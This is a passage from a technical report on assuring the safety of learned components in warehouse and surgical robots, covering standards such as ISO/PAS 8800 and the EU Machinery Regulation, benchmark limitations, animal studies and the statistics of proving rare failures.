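| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the stop logic |
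| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool writes a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned planner avoids people, so the scanner has to stop the robot less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Learned software sorts orders on a separate computer |

The second answer is a technology class. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known set of methods would reduce the risk of Class III technology enough. At usage level D the class does not matter, because the usual standards apply to the barrier between the AI and the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which a component may keep learning in service. At every other level, Class III technology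 has no accepted route to certification.

The scheme is useful for the most important design decision for the warehouse robot, which is whether a learned component should trigger the stop. If the manufacturer keeps the laser scanner and puts the learned component in the planner, the component is at level C or D. If the learned component triggers the stop, it is at A1, and whether it can be assured depends on its class. But the document says only that deep learning models are more likely to belong in Class II or III, while the ordinary software libraries beneath them can be Class I. A manufacturer and an assessor could therefore disagree about whether the same detector can be assured at all.

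TR 5469 is a technical report, which only gives information, so nobody can comply with it. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. No part appears to have been published since. O'Brien also expects the next edition of IEC 61508 to turn the contents of TR 5469 into requirements.

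Road vehicles are further along. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It adds requirements for the data to those for the vehicle. Developers must specify the data set, look for gaps in it, analyse how its faults could cause harm and verify it. They must also build an assurance argument, much like the safety cases described earlier, and investigate safety-related events once the vehicles are on the road. O'Brien reports that there is no agreement yet on how to meet these requirements, including how to show that the risk from AI is acceptably low. ISO has registered a project to expand the document into a series, with one part covering general requirements and others giving more detail on methods such as machine learning.

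### Nine frames in a factory

Kurzidem and colleagues applied the ISO/PAS 8800 process to a robot arm in a factory hall where people walk and driverless vehicles carry goods. The arm should stop for people but keep working when a vehicle passes. A laser scanner cannot do this because it reacts to both, so the study instead uses a learned detector to find people in images from three ceiling cameras. The study assumes that the vehicles have their own non-AI stop for people, so it tests a learned stop only for the fixed arm.

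The team set a target of level b, fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They then tested the detector on 2,520 frames that included many hard cases, such as people hidden behind boxes or fully covered by clothing. It missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or about 25 per cent. They proposed to combine consecutive frames, so that the system fails only if it misses the person in all of them:

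0.2518ⁿ < 1/100,000, which gives n ≥ 9.

The left side is the probability of missing a person in one series of n frames, but the limit on the right is a rate per hour, so the two can't be compared directly. If people enter the area ten times an hour, nine frames give about 4 misses per 100,000 hours, four times the limit. Eleven frames would meet the limit but make the reaction slightly slower.

The calculation's other weakness is that, like the 15-frame argument for the warehouse robot, it holds only if the misses are independent. The paper acknowledges this weakness, which no number of frames can fix. It illustrates a person bending down to tie a shoe, who keeps much the same pose for far longer than nine frames.

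The team's remedies are more promising than the calculation. To detect people hidden from one camera, the team uses several. For unusual poses, it adds a conventional motion detector, which reacts to changes in the picture without recognising a person. That would probably detect someone kneeling to tie a shoe, since hands and shoulders move. It may not detect an unconscious person on the floor, and it needs some way to ignore passing vehicles, or the arm will stop for them too. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes the wider project's person detection system as a prototype.

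### An Amazon analysis of a robot in which nothing breaks

At an MIT workshop in March 2026, Gianpiero Negri of Amazon Robotics presented a hazard analysis of a warehouse robot much like the one here, with a top speed of 2.0 metres per second. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) uses STPA, a method developed by Leveson, the critic of safety cases. Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They ask how each command could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, too early, too late or too long, and then look for causes.

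In Negri's starting design, a neural network combines laser and camera data, and the stop command depends on the result. The analysis found nine unsafe commands and described nine selected causes, most of which involve no hardware failure. In one, the network fails to recognise workers because they wear yellow vests that did not appear in the training data. In another, a change in the colour of the lighting lowers the network's accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months, and no alarm goes off because every part is working.

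A third cause is growth. The company runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2.0 metres per second, the extra delay adds 0.32 metres to the stopping distance, so a protective field of exactly 2.6 metres would now be too short.

These figures come from scenarios, not from measurements on Amazon's robots, so they show what a list of component failures would leave out but not how often it happens. The proposed target of detecting hazards in at least 98 per cent of 50,000 scenarios does not measure frequency either. A robot could meet it and still miss hazards in 1,000 scenarios, and nobody can convert that number into failures per hour without knowing how common each scenario is.

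Negri also derives speed limits of 1.0 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 within 1 metre. With the reaction time and brakes used above, a robot at full speed travels 2.1 metres while slowing to 1.0 metre per second, so it has to detect the person from 4.1 metres away. Negri proposes enforcing the limits with a supervisor, a kind of runtime monitor discussed in a later section. The slides count all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but this refers only to the design, since Amazon had not yet scheduled the pilot with ten robots.

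### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation matters more for learned components now that the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery.

The regulation lists the products that need special assessment in two groups. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such a system built in, though only that system needs the assessment. Part A products always need a notified body, whichever standards the manufacturer follows. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's full quality system or check a single unit. Part B includes ordinary devices that detect people, such as laser scanners. Manufacturers can assess these without a notified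 body if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU has recognised as matching its legal requirements, and those standards cover everything relevant.

A detector that stopped learning before sale does not obviously have "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover only components that continue to learn in service, or any component whose behaviour came from training. The choice of reading may make little difference for the warehouse robot at first. Under the narrower reading, its detector would fall into Part B, but the manufacturer would still need a notified body as long as no harmonised standard covers learned detection.

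The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space and to be correctable at any time. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. After a collision, an investigator could then find out whether the detector missed the worker or detected the worker too late.

A manufacturer that uses a laser scanner to stop the robot and limits learning to the planner avoids the compulsory assessment, because the planner does not ensure a safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial as well as a technical reason to keep learned components out of the stopping function.

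### Has anyone certified a learned person detector?

One product appears to qualify. In April 2025, the Czech company Invanta announced a certificate for NeuraSafe, a camera that stops machines when it detects a person in a dangerous area. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) calls the certificate the first of its kind and gives its level as SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. According to *NeuraSafe ochrání s pomocí AI životy na automatizovaných pracovištích* in the Czech trade paper Technický týdeník, TÜV issued the certificate, and the camera slows the robot in an orange zone and stops it in a red zone. Brno Region describes Invanta's system in general as a small box with a camera and a neural network.

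SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, ten times the upper limit for level d. Invanta presents NeuraSafe as protection for machines, robotic workstations and production lines. A camera fixed above a press also has an easier task than one on a moving robot, because its background hardly changes.

Invanta has not published the product's architecture or the evidence behind the certificate. TÜV may have accepted test results for the network itself, which would set a precedent for other learned detectors. Or it may have relied mostly on conventional checks built around the network, which would be ordinary safety engineering. A buyer cannot tell which from the SIL 1 rating.

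The label "safe AI camera" can provide even less assurance. LUIS Technology sells one for commercial vehicles and mobile machinery. The company's *World innovation* lists safety features including dirt detection, a safe start-up, a dedicated safety processor and dependable communication. These protect against a dirty lens or a corrupted message, but none of them shows that the network recognises a crouching person. The camera also currently warns a driver instead of braking.

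No learned detector appears to have been certified to level d as the stop function of a mobile robot. Among sensors that measure distance, SICK's *safeVisionary2* (2023), a 3D time-of-flight camera, has level c. Sonair's ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor, received a level d certificate from exida in June 2026, with a dangerous failure rate below 1.5 per 10 million hours. ADAR One detects people above and below a laser scanner's plane, up to 5 metres away. New Equipment Digest describes it as an independent layer beneath a robot's cameras and AI.

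Manufacturers can use a learned detector to plan the route and a certified distance sensor to stop the robot. The experts at Troubitsyna and colleagues' seminar saw such an arrangement as a way to gain confidence, but warned that it gives up much of the benefit of learning. For example, the distance sensor will stop the robot even if the detector correctly classifies the object ahead as an empty carton.

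## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

A distance sensor cannot tell one duct from another, so the gallbladder robot has to depend on learned components, and developers mostly support such components with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. If a system earns sᵢ on case i, its score on n cases is normally the average:

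score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n.

A hospital or warehouse company needs to know how well the system performs in its operating domain, meaning the patients, procedures, lighting, speeds and obstacles it is meant to work with. Like the benchmark score, this is an average, but it weights each situation by how often it arises in use. The benchmark score estimates it well only if the test cases resemble real situations, in roughly the right proportions, and the scoring rule penalises the errors that cause harm.

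### What the scoring rule rewards

BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) is a set of 300 simulated obstacle courses, each five metres square, that a small wheeled robot has to cross without touching anything. A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores the ideal time divided by the actual time, limited to the range 0.125 to 0.5.

*CeDR-Nav* (2026) compares a learned navigation policy with another method, DRL-DCLP, on all 300 courses. The new policy collided on 3.00 per cent of them and scored 0.4313, while DRL-DCLP collided on 6.67 per cent and scored 0.4200. DRL-DCLP collided more than twice as often, yet its score was less than 3 per cent lower, because a run scores 0 whether the robot crashes or stops and never arrives. In a warehouse, a crash might break a worker's ankle, whereas a stopped robot would delay an order.

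A change that improves a robot's score can also make the robot more dangerous. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) developed a policy that removes the appendix from rabbits, and compared 31 designs in a simulator. A common score for such a policy is its prediction error, the average difference between the movements it proposes and those a surgeon made in the same recorded situation. As the team let training adjust more of the network that processes the images, the error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed more than 10 millimetres from its entry port rose from 6 to 69 per cent. A likely reason, given earlier, is that a policy's small errors lead it into situations its training data didn't cover.

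### Eight gallbladders

The gallbladder robot has a real counterpart, the Johns Hopkins robot mentioned earlier. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), that robot clipped and cut the duct and artery on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. None of the eight had appeared in its training data, and it completed all of them without human intervention.

The team trained the policy on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 other pig gallbladders. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset that matches this description, contains about 20 hours of recordings from 34 gallbladders, so the average demonstration lasts about four seconds. The recordings come from the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the da Vinci robot, and combine video from several cameras with the arms' movements. Some demonstrations show a task going well. In others, the operator deliberately put the robot in a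 bad position, for example with a gripper that had missed the gallbladder, and then showed how to recover.

The policy has two levels. The upper level takes camera images and produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that selects one of the two. The lower level turns the selected instruction into movements. A surgeon can therefore read what the robot is about to attempt and correct it in words.

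Clipping and cutting consists of 17 tasks. The robot first grips the gallbladder and pulls it taut, then has to clip and cut both the duct and the artery. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for the same operation in simulation, defines success for the duct. The clip applier has to close around the duct, open again and leave the clip in place. After three clips, the scissors have to cut between the second and the third.

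A perfect result is harder to achieve over a long sequence of tasks. If a robot completes each task with probability r, and the tasks are independent, it completes all 17 with probability r¹⁷. At 99 per cent per task, that is 84 per cent. The SRT-H robot did better largely because it could correct its own errors. It did so about six times per operation, according to ZME Science, or roughly once every three tasks. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* show a gripper that misses the gallbladder and a clip applier that overshoots. In another, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the upper policy redirects it to one.

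That last error is close to the hazard surgeons fear most, but a run that includes it counts as a success if the robot recovers. A safety assessor would want to know how many such near misses occurred, how close the jaws came to closing, and whether the upper policy ever failed to detect one.

Kim and colleagues also ran ablations, which test how much each part of a system contributes by removing it. They separately removed the corrective instructions, the wrist cameras, the upper level's extra training on corrections from live runs, and the division into two levels. They concluded that the two-level design improved recovery from bad positions. According to Electronics360, the robot was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

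Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* reports that the researchers made some of the tests harder by changing the robot's starting position and adding a blood-like dye. But the organs were dead, so they did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The robot also did not free the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue beforehand or detach the gallbladder from the liver afterwards, which a surgeon does as part of the full operation.

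The earlier stage matters most for safety. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that found a visual illusion was the main cause of 97 per cent of them. To avoid confusing the ducts, surgeons try to clear the area until they can see that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder, which is called the "critical view of safety". A robot that starts with two exposed tubes skips most of this work. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* calls the cystic duct "the left tube", which is enough in that setting but could be fatal if a surgeon relied on it in an inflamed abdomen.

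Eight successes are also too few to rule out a high failure rate, as the next section calculates.

### Living animals

In 2026, Yee and colleagues tested a learned policy on live animals. They attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded surgeons removing the appendix from four live rabbits, and trained the policy on 849 of these demonstrations. The policy then controlled two robot arms operating on four other rabbits, with the electric current for cutting tissue switched on. It completed three of the four operations, each in a single run of 15 to 34 seconds from approach to cut. All four rabbits survived the week of observation without visible abnormalities.

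In the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm started in an awkward joint position. A conventional controller stopped the arm before the learned policy could act, and a surgeon finished by hand. The score of three out of four therefore understates the policy's performance, though it is accurate for the whole robot. An assessor concerned with patients would treat it as a score for the whole robot, because a patient is no better off when the conventional part fails instead of the learned one.

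Besides supervising, the surgeon had to give the policy the current phase of the operation, because the component meant to recognise the phase from the video matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6 per cent of the time. The surgeon also placed the instruments before each run. The operation was therefore less autonomous than SRT-H's on the scale described earlier, although the setting was much more realistic.

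Other work on live animals is narrower or involves less autonomy. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) shows two example runs in which a policy reached for, grasped and stretched the bowel of a live pig while a person controlled the other instrument. In July 2026, surgeons remotely controlled a humanoid robot to remove a pig's gallbladder, which tested the robot's body and the connection (Shi, 2026, *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*). No published study appears to have let a learned policy clip or cut tissue in a patient.

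### Recognition in another hospital

Image recognition has come closer to routine surgery, and researchers can test it on recordings without risk to anyone. Yet when Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports on software that recognises anatomy or judges safety during gallbladder removal, they found that 24 had stopped at offline or internal tests. Eight used data from a later period, another hospital or several hospitals, six tried the software in operating rooms, and one followed it after deployment. None showed a reduction in bile duct injuries, and difficult operations were underrepresented in the data.

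In *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how such software performs outside the hospital where it was trained. Their model identifies the current phase of a robotic prostate removal once a second. The team trained separate copies in London, Milan and Beijing, each on 28 to 30 local recordings. On new recordings from its own hospital, the Milan copy identified the right phase in 87 per cent of frames and the Beijing copy in 89 per cent. On nine London recordings, their accuracy fell to 72 and 63 per cent.

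The copy trained in London scored 93 per cent on the London recordings, so those recordings were not simply harder. Surgeons at the three hospitals perform the steps in different orders. The surgeon dissects the tip of the prostate before cutting through the front of the bladder neck in 27 of the 35 Beijing recordings and in none of the London ones. Part of the drop may also come from labelling, because the Milan and Beijing copies had learned some phase names that London does not use, and the team counted those answers as errors.

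The averages conceal much larger differences between phases. For example, the Beijing copy recognised only 13 per cent of the frames in which London surgeons were dissecting the back of the bladder neck. It allotted about two minutes per operation to this phase instead of 16. When Liu and colleagues averaged the outputs of the Milan and Beijing copies, overall accuracy on the London recordings rose to 75 per cent, but recognition of the same phase fell to 26 per cent from the Milan copy's 49. A hospital that chose the combined version for its higher score would have made the software worse at one of the more delicate parts of the operation. (With only nine recordings, the overall gain of three points could also be chance.)

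Gallbladder operations show the same pattern. In *Inter-hospital transferability of AI*, Renz-Kiefel, Lünse and colleagues (2025) trained a phase recogniser on 104 public recordings from three centres. It did significantly worse on their own hospital's operations than a version trained locally, which reached about 80 per cent. Training on both sets of recordings worked best. This suggests a practical remedy, but each hospital would need some labelled recordings of its own, and the manufacturer's published score would be for a slightly different product from the one the hospital used.

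### Two detectors with the same score

The earlier calculations with 15 and nine frames depended on whether a detector's misses are independent, which a score per frame does not reveal. Suppose two person detectors each miss 1 per cent of frames on the same benchmark, and the warehouse robot hits someone only if its detector misses the person ten times in a row. If the first detector's misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is

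0.01¹⁰ = 1/100,000,000,000,000,000,000,

or one in 10²⁰. The second detector recognises 99 people in 100 in every frame and always misses the hundredth, so for this detector the probability is one in 100.

Real detectors fall between these extremes, but most of the range is closer to the second than it looks. Let c be the share of people a detector always misses, and q the probability that it misses anyone else in a given frame. Then

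miss rate per frame = c + (1 − c)q,

probability of ten misses in a row = c + (1 − c)q¹⁰.

If c is 0.1 per cent and q is 0.9 per cent, the detector again misses about 1 per cent of frames, but nine-tenths of its misses are harmless flickers. The second formula still gives about one in 1,000, because q¹⁰ is negligible compared with c. Engineers who reduce q will therefore raise the benchmark score without meaningfully reducing the danger.

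Counting misses per person instead of per frame can measure c, provided the benchmark contains enough different people. If a detector always misses a particular 1 per cent of people, a benchmark with a million frames of 50 volunteers has a 60 per cent chance of including none of them.

Repeated attempts on the same organ also need to be counted with caution. *EndoRSI* (2026) tested policies that steer an endoscopic robot through pig windpipes, in 231 attempts on only six windpipes. It treated each windpipe as an independent biological case and the repeated attempts in it as technical repetitions. By this standard, SRT-H's training data contains about 34 cases, although the researchers recorded thousands of demonstrations on them.

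### Cardboard boxes in Vienna

The annual BARN Challenge compares navigation software in simulation and then on real robots. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round. The simulated part consisted of ten runs on each of 50 courses that the teams had not seen. The best teams qualified for the physical part in Vienna in June 2026, and four took part. They competed on three courses built from 200 cardboard boxes, where the robot often had only a few centimetres to spare.

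A successful simulated run earns at most 0.5, so a team's score sets a lower limit on its success rate. IN2BOT scored 0.4975, so it must have succeeded in at least 99.5 per cent of its runs.

| Team | Simulation score | Simulated runs completed, at least | Physical runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 99.5% | 7 of 9 |
| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 97.6% | 5 of 9 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 96.3% | 0 of 9 |
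| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 90.3% | 3 of 9 |

The teams' simulation ranking did not match their ranking with the real robot in Vienna. UFAM + INDT did well in simulation but completed nothing in Vienna, while Team Robo had the lowest simulation score of the four teams and came third. A fifth team withdrew because it could not get its software running on the real robot.

The physical results also make the robots look more reliable than they were. On each course, teams had a "cold" run without any tuning, then five timed runs, of which the best three counted. Counting every run, IN2BOT and EW-Glab each completed seven of 18, but EW-Glab lost because of the best-three rule. Across all teams, only one of the 12 cold runs succeeded. That figure matters most to a warehouse company, because a robot's first day in a new building is also a run without tuning.

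Some of the gap has causes other than simulation. The organisers made the physical courses harder this year, and wireless interference kept EW-Glab from connecting to its robot for most of one session. Learning cannot be the cause, because no team in the finals used it. Xiao and colleagues think such tight courses favour classical methods, which engineers can inspect and adjust on the spot.

All the obstacles at the BARN Challenge in Vienna were static, and the organisers plan to keep them static because few teams work on moving obstacles. A perfect BARN score would therefore be no evidence that a robot avoids a worker who steps into its path.

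The success rate of learned navigation also varies with the building. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) tested COMPASS, a learned navigation system, on a simulated warehouse robot called iw.hub, with 640 runs in each environment. The version trained for that robot reached its goal in 85 per cent of runs in one warehouse, 76 per cent in another and 58 per cent in an office. A version meant to drive several types of robot succeeded in 66, 70 and 36 per cent of runs in the same environments.

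### Robots run by general-purpose models

Some robots now run on general-purpose models, which can attempt many tasks without separate programming for each. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Ordinary language models are less reliable at controlling a robot. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

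A success rate of 96 per cent means one failure in 25 attempts, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A factory can tolerate a part left in the wrong tray that often, but not a robot arm swinging into a worker.

Results for the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, show how much such a figure depends on the choice of tasks. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but screwed one in in 36 per cent. It tied a rubbish bag in 44 per cent of attempts, handled a ziplock bag in 40 per cent and used a dustpan in 32 per cent. The average of the five tasks is 49 per cent, but it falls to 38 per cent if the unscrewing task is left out.

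A benchmark score also depends on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. A manufacturer that puts the same model in another robot therefore has to measure again.

### From simulator to patient

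Developers of surgical robots usually test in a series of increasingly realistic settings.

| Setting | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Thousands of cheap, repeatable runs, including dangerous ones | Real tissue, real camera images and any effect nobody programmed |
| Phantom, an artificial model of the body | The real robot, with its delays and play in the joints | Tissue that tears, and differences between bodies |
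| Excised organ | Real tissue and natural variation | Breathing, circulation and neighbouring organs |
| Live animal | Movement, bleeding and recovery afterwards | Human anatomy and, usually, disease |
| Patient | The operating domain itself | Patients and hospitals outside the study |

How well a test result carries over to patients depends on the component. An arm that positions its tip accurately in a phantom will probably do so in a patient. Testing a duct detector on a phantom provides little evidence of how it will perform in a patient, because the phantom's ducts look the way the maker painted them. Testing it on a healthy pig doesn't provide much more.

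Yee and colleagues' work allows a rare comparison between results in a simulator, on a cadaver and in live animals. In the simulator, the design they chose strayed too far from an entry port in three of 16 runs. It never did so in about 18 minutes of control on a rabbit cadaver, and neither did the retrained version in live animals. The simulator therefore overestimated this hazard, but it correctly revealed a problem with automatic phase recognition, which cut the share of simulated runs with a successful lift of the appendix from 81 to 31 per cent. On the cadaver, phase recognition jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds because the images differed from those in its training data. (A later section covers ways to detect unfamiliar images.) Cadaver recordings were also a weak substitute for live ones in training. They reduced the prediction error when the team had only a quarter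 of its live recordings, but made almost no difference when it had them all.

The team used its simulator to choose between designs, then tested the chosen design on real equipment. This was sensible because a simulator can rank designs correctly even if the failure rates it predicts are wrong. A manufacturer that wanted to replace an animal study with simulated operations would need a far more accurate simulator.

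V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, turns this intuition into a procedure for medical devices. The manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer and what part the simulation will play in the answer. It then judges the risk of relying on the simulation, which depends on how much weight the simulation carries relative to other evidence and how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone. The greater the risk, the stronger the evidence for the simulation's credibility has to be. That evidence includes checks that the software solves its equations correctly, comparisons with physical experiments, estimates of uncertainty and an argument that the experiments were relevant to the intended use. The FDA adopted much the same approach in its 2023 guidance on the credibility of simulations in device submissions.

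Suppose the gallbladder robot's manufacturer wants to show that the clip applier stays on target while the patient breathes. It could simulate the movement, then mount an artificial duct on a moving platform and compare the measured distances with the simulated ones. If they agree to within half a millimetre, the simulation is credible for this question. That agreement would not be a reason to trust the simulation to test whether the robot can find the duct, because the manufacturer would not have compared simulated images with real ones.

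Comparing a detector's total misses in real and simulated images can be misleading. Suppose engineers rebuild 200 real warehouse scenes in a simulator, and the person detector misses ten workers in the real images and ten in the simulated ones. If it misses the same ten, the simulator reproduces the conditions that make the detector fail. If it misses different workers, the equal totals are a coincidence, and testing a million more simulated scenes would reveal the detector's weaknesses in the simulator but not in the warehouse. The engineers therefore have to compare the results scene by scene. The driverless-train project described earlier never managed to show that its synthetic images were close enough to real ones.

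Newer simulators are themselves learned. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* uses a model that generates video of what the camera would see as the robot moves, so nobody has to program how tissue stretches. The model can generate impossible events, such as a surgical clip vanishing, and the evaluators count a run as a failure if such an anomaly affects the outcome. This rule is cautious about visible errors, but it doesn't catch generated tissue that looks right and yields more easily than real tissue would. The FDA's 2023 guidance offers little help because it covers simulations based on physics or known mechanisms, not those that are purely machine learning. A manufacturer that tests a learned policy in a learned simulator would have to justify both, and would need real operations to check either one.

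## How much testing a claim of rare failure requires

Eight successful operations show that the Johns Hopkins robot can clip and cut a pig's duct and artery, but they provide much less evidence about how often it would fail.

Reliability is the probability of working without dangerous failure over a stated number of uses or hours in the operating domain. If each operation by the gallbladder robot fails with probability p, its reliability over n operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. A hospital that removes 300 gallbladders a year with an injury rate of 0.3 per cent therefore has a 59 per cent chance of at least one injury in that time. For a machine that runs continuously, engineers use a failure rate λ per hour, and the reliability over t hours is e^(−λt).

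Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend measuring failures per use for a system that acts only when something else becomes unsafe. A warehouse robot's stop function is such a system, although machinery standards grade it by failures per hour. Engineers can convert between the two measures using the number of encounters per hour.

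### The bound from trials without failure

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without failure. A robot with failure probability p would do this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p for which that probability is below 5 per cent. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is poor for eight trials, but the exact formula gives 31 per cent. A robot that failed in 31 per cent of operations would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing eight in a row.

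| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 operations | 2,995 |
| Fewer than 3 bile duct injuries in 1,000 operations | 998 |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 person in 100,000 approaches | About 300,000 |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 person in 2 million encounters | About 6 million |
| Fewer than 1 dangerous failure per million hours | About 3 million hours, or 342 robot-years |

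The third row is the target from the earlier safety case, and the fourth is the target from the calculation for performance level d. If testers staged one approach a minute for eight hours a day, 300,000 approaches would take 625 days.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a robot worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that this particular robot has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough, because that chance also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before the test.

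The target of three injuries in 1,000 operations is based on human surgeons' injury rate. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies covering 6,513,599 gallbladder removals without robots between 1989 and 2016. Surgeons injured the bile duct in 18,259 of them, or 0.28 per cent. But the rate depends heavily on what researchers count. One British study in the analysis counted only injuries that needed reconstruction and found a rate of 0.09 per cent, while a Swedish one found 1.46 per cent. A robot would need about 3,300 operations without a bile duct injury to show that it matched the British rate, and about 200 to show that it matched the Swedish rate.

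The choice of patients also affects what a test can show. In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025) studied older Americans insured by Medicare. After ordinary keyhole surgery, 0.15 per cent of low-risk patients and 0.33 per cent of high-risk patients had a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair. A robot tested in 1,000 operations on low-risk patients could meet a limit of 0.3 per cent and still injure those patients twice as often as a surgeon would.

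To have a good chance of passing, a robot must be much safer than the limit. If its true injury rate is 0.1 per cent, a third of the human rate, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 998 operations without an injury. At 0.03 per cent, the chance rises to 74 per cent. A test that allows one injury requires about 1,580 operations instead of 998. The manufacturer must choose between these tests in advance, because extending a failed test gives a dangerous robot a second chance to pass.

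Surgeons have the same difficulty evaluating their own methods. Burns and colleagues describe two studies that compared the critical view of safety with other ways of exposing the duct. Injuries were so rare in both that neither could detect a difference.

### The case against testing alone

In 1993 two papers argued that nobody can establish very low failure rates by testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, as aviation requires of some equipment. Testing one unit until it failed would take about ten billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

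Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether engineers could shorten testing by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first fix and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. They explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

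Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same input about once in a million. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two person detectors trained on similar images will probably miss some of the same people, so engineers cannot multiply their miss rates to calculate how often both will fail.

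Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it only even odds of running another t hours without failure. Showing that the median time to the next failure is a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

The warehouse robot's target is much less demanding. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliable" for rates below one failure in ten million hours, and would class one per million hours as moderate reliability. A manufacturer with 1,000 robots running day and night would accumulate three million hours in about four months, so test time is a smaller obstacle than the four premises behind the calculation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stress that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show,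 since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

### Four premises and what learning does to them

The trials must be independent. Suppose the gallbladder robot's duct detector works badly with one model of camera, which one hospital in ten uses, and the robot causes injuries in 5 per cent of operations at those hospitals and in none elsewhere. The average injury rate across all hospitals is 0.5 per cent. If a manufacturer ran 1,000 operations at 1,000 randomly chosen hospitals, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing no injuries. If it ran them all at three randomly chosen hospitals, the chance would be 73 per cent, which is the chance that none of the three uses that camera. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that once engineers allow for correlated tests, a record without failures can justify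 less confidence than a record with a few.

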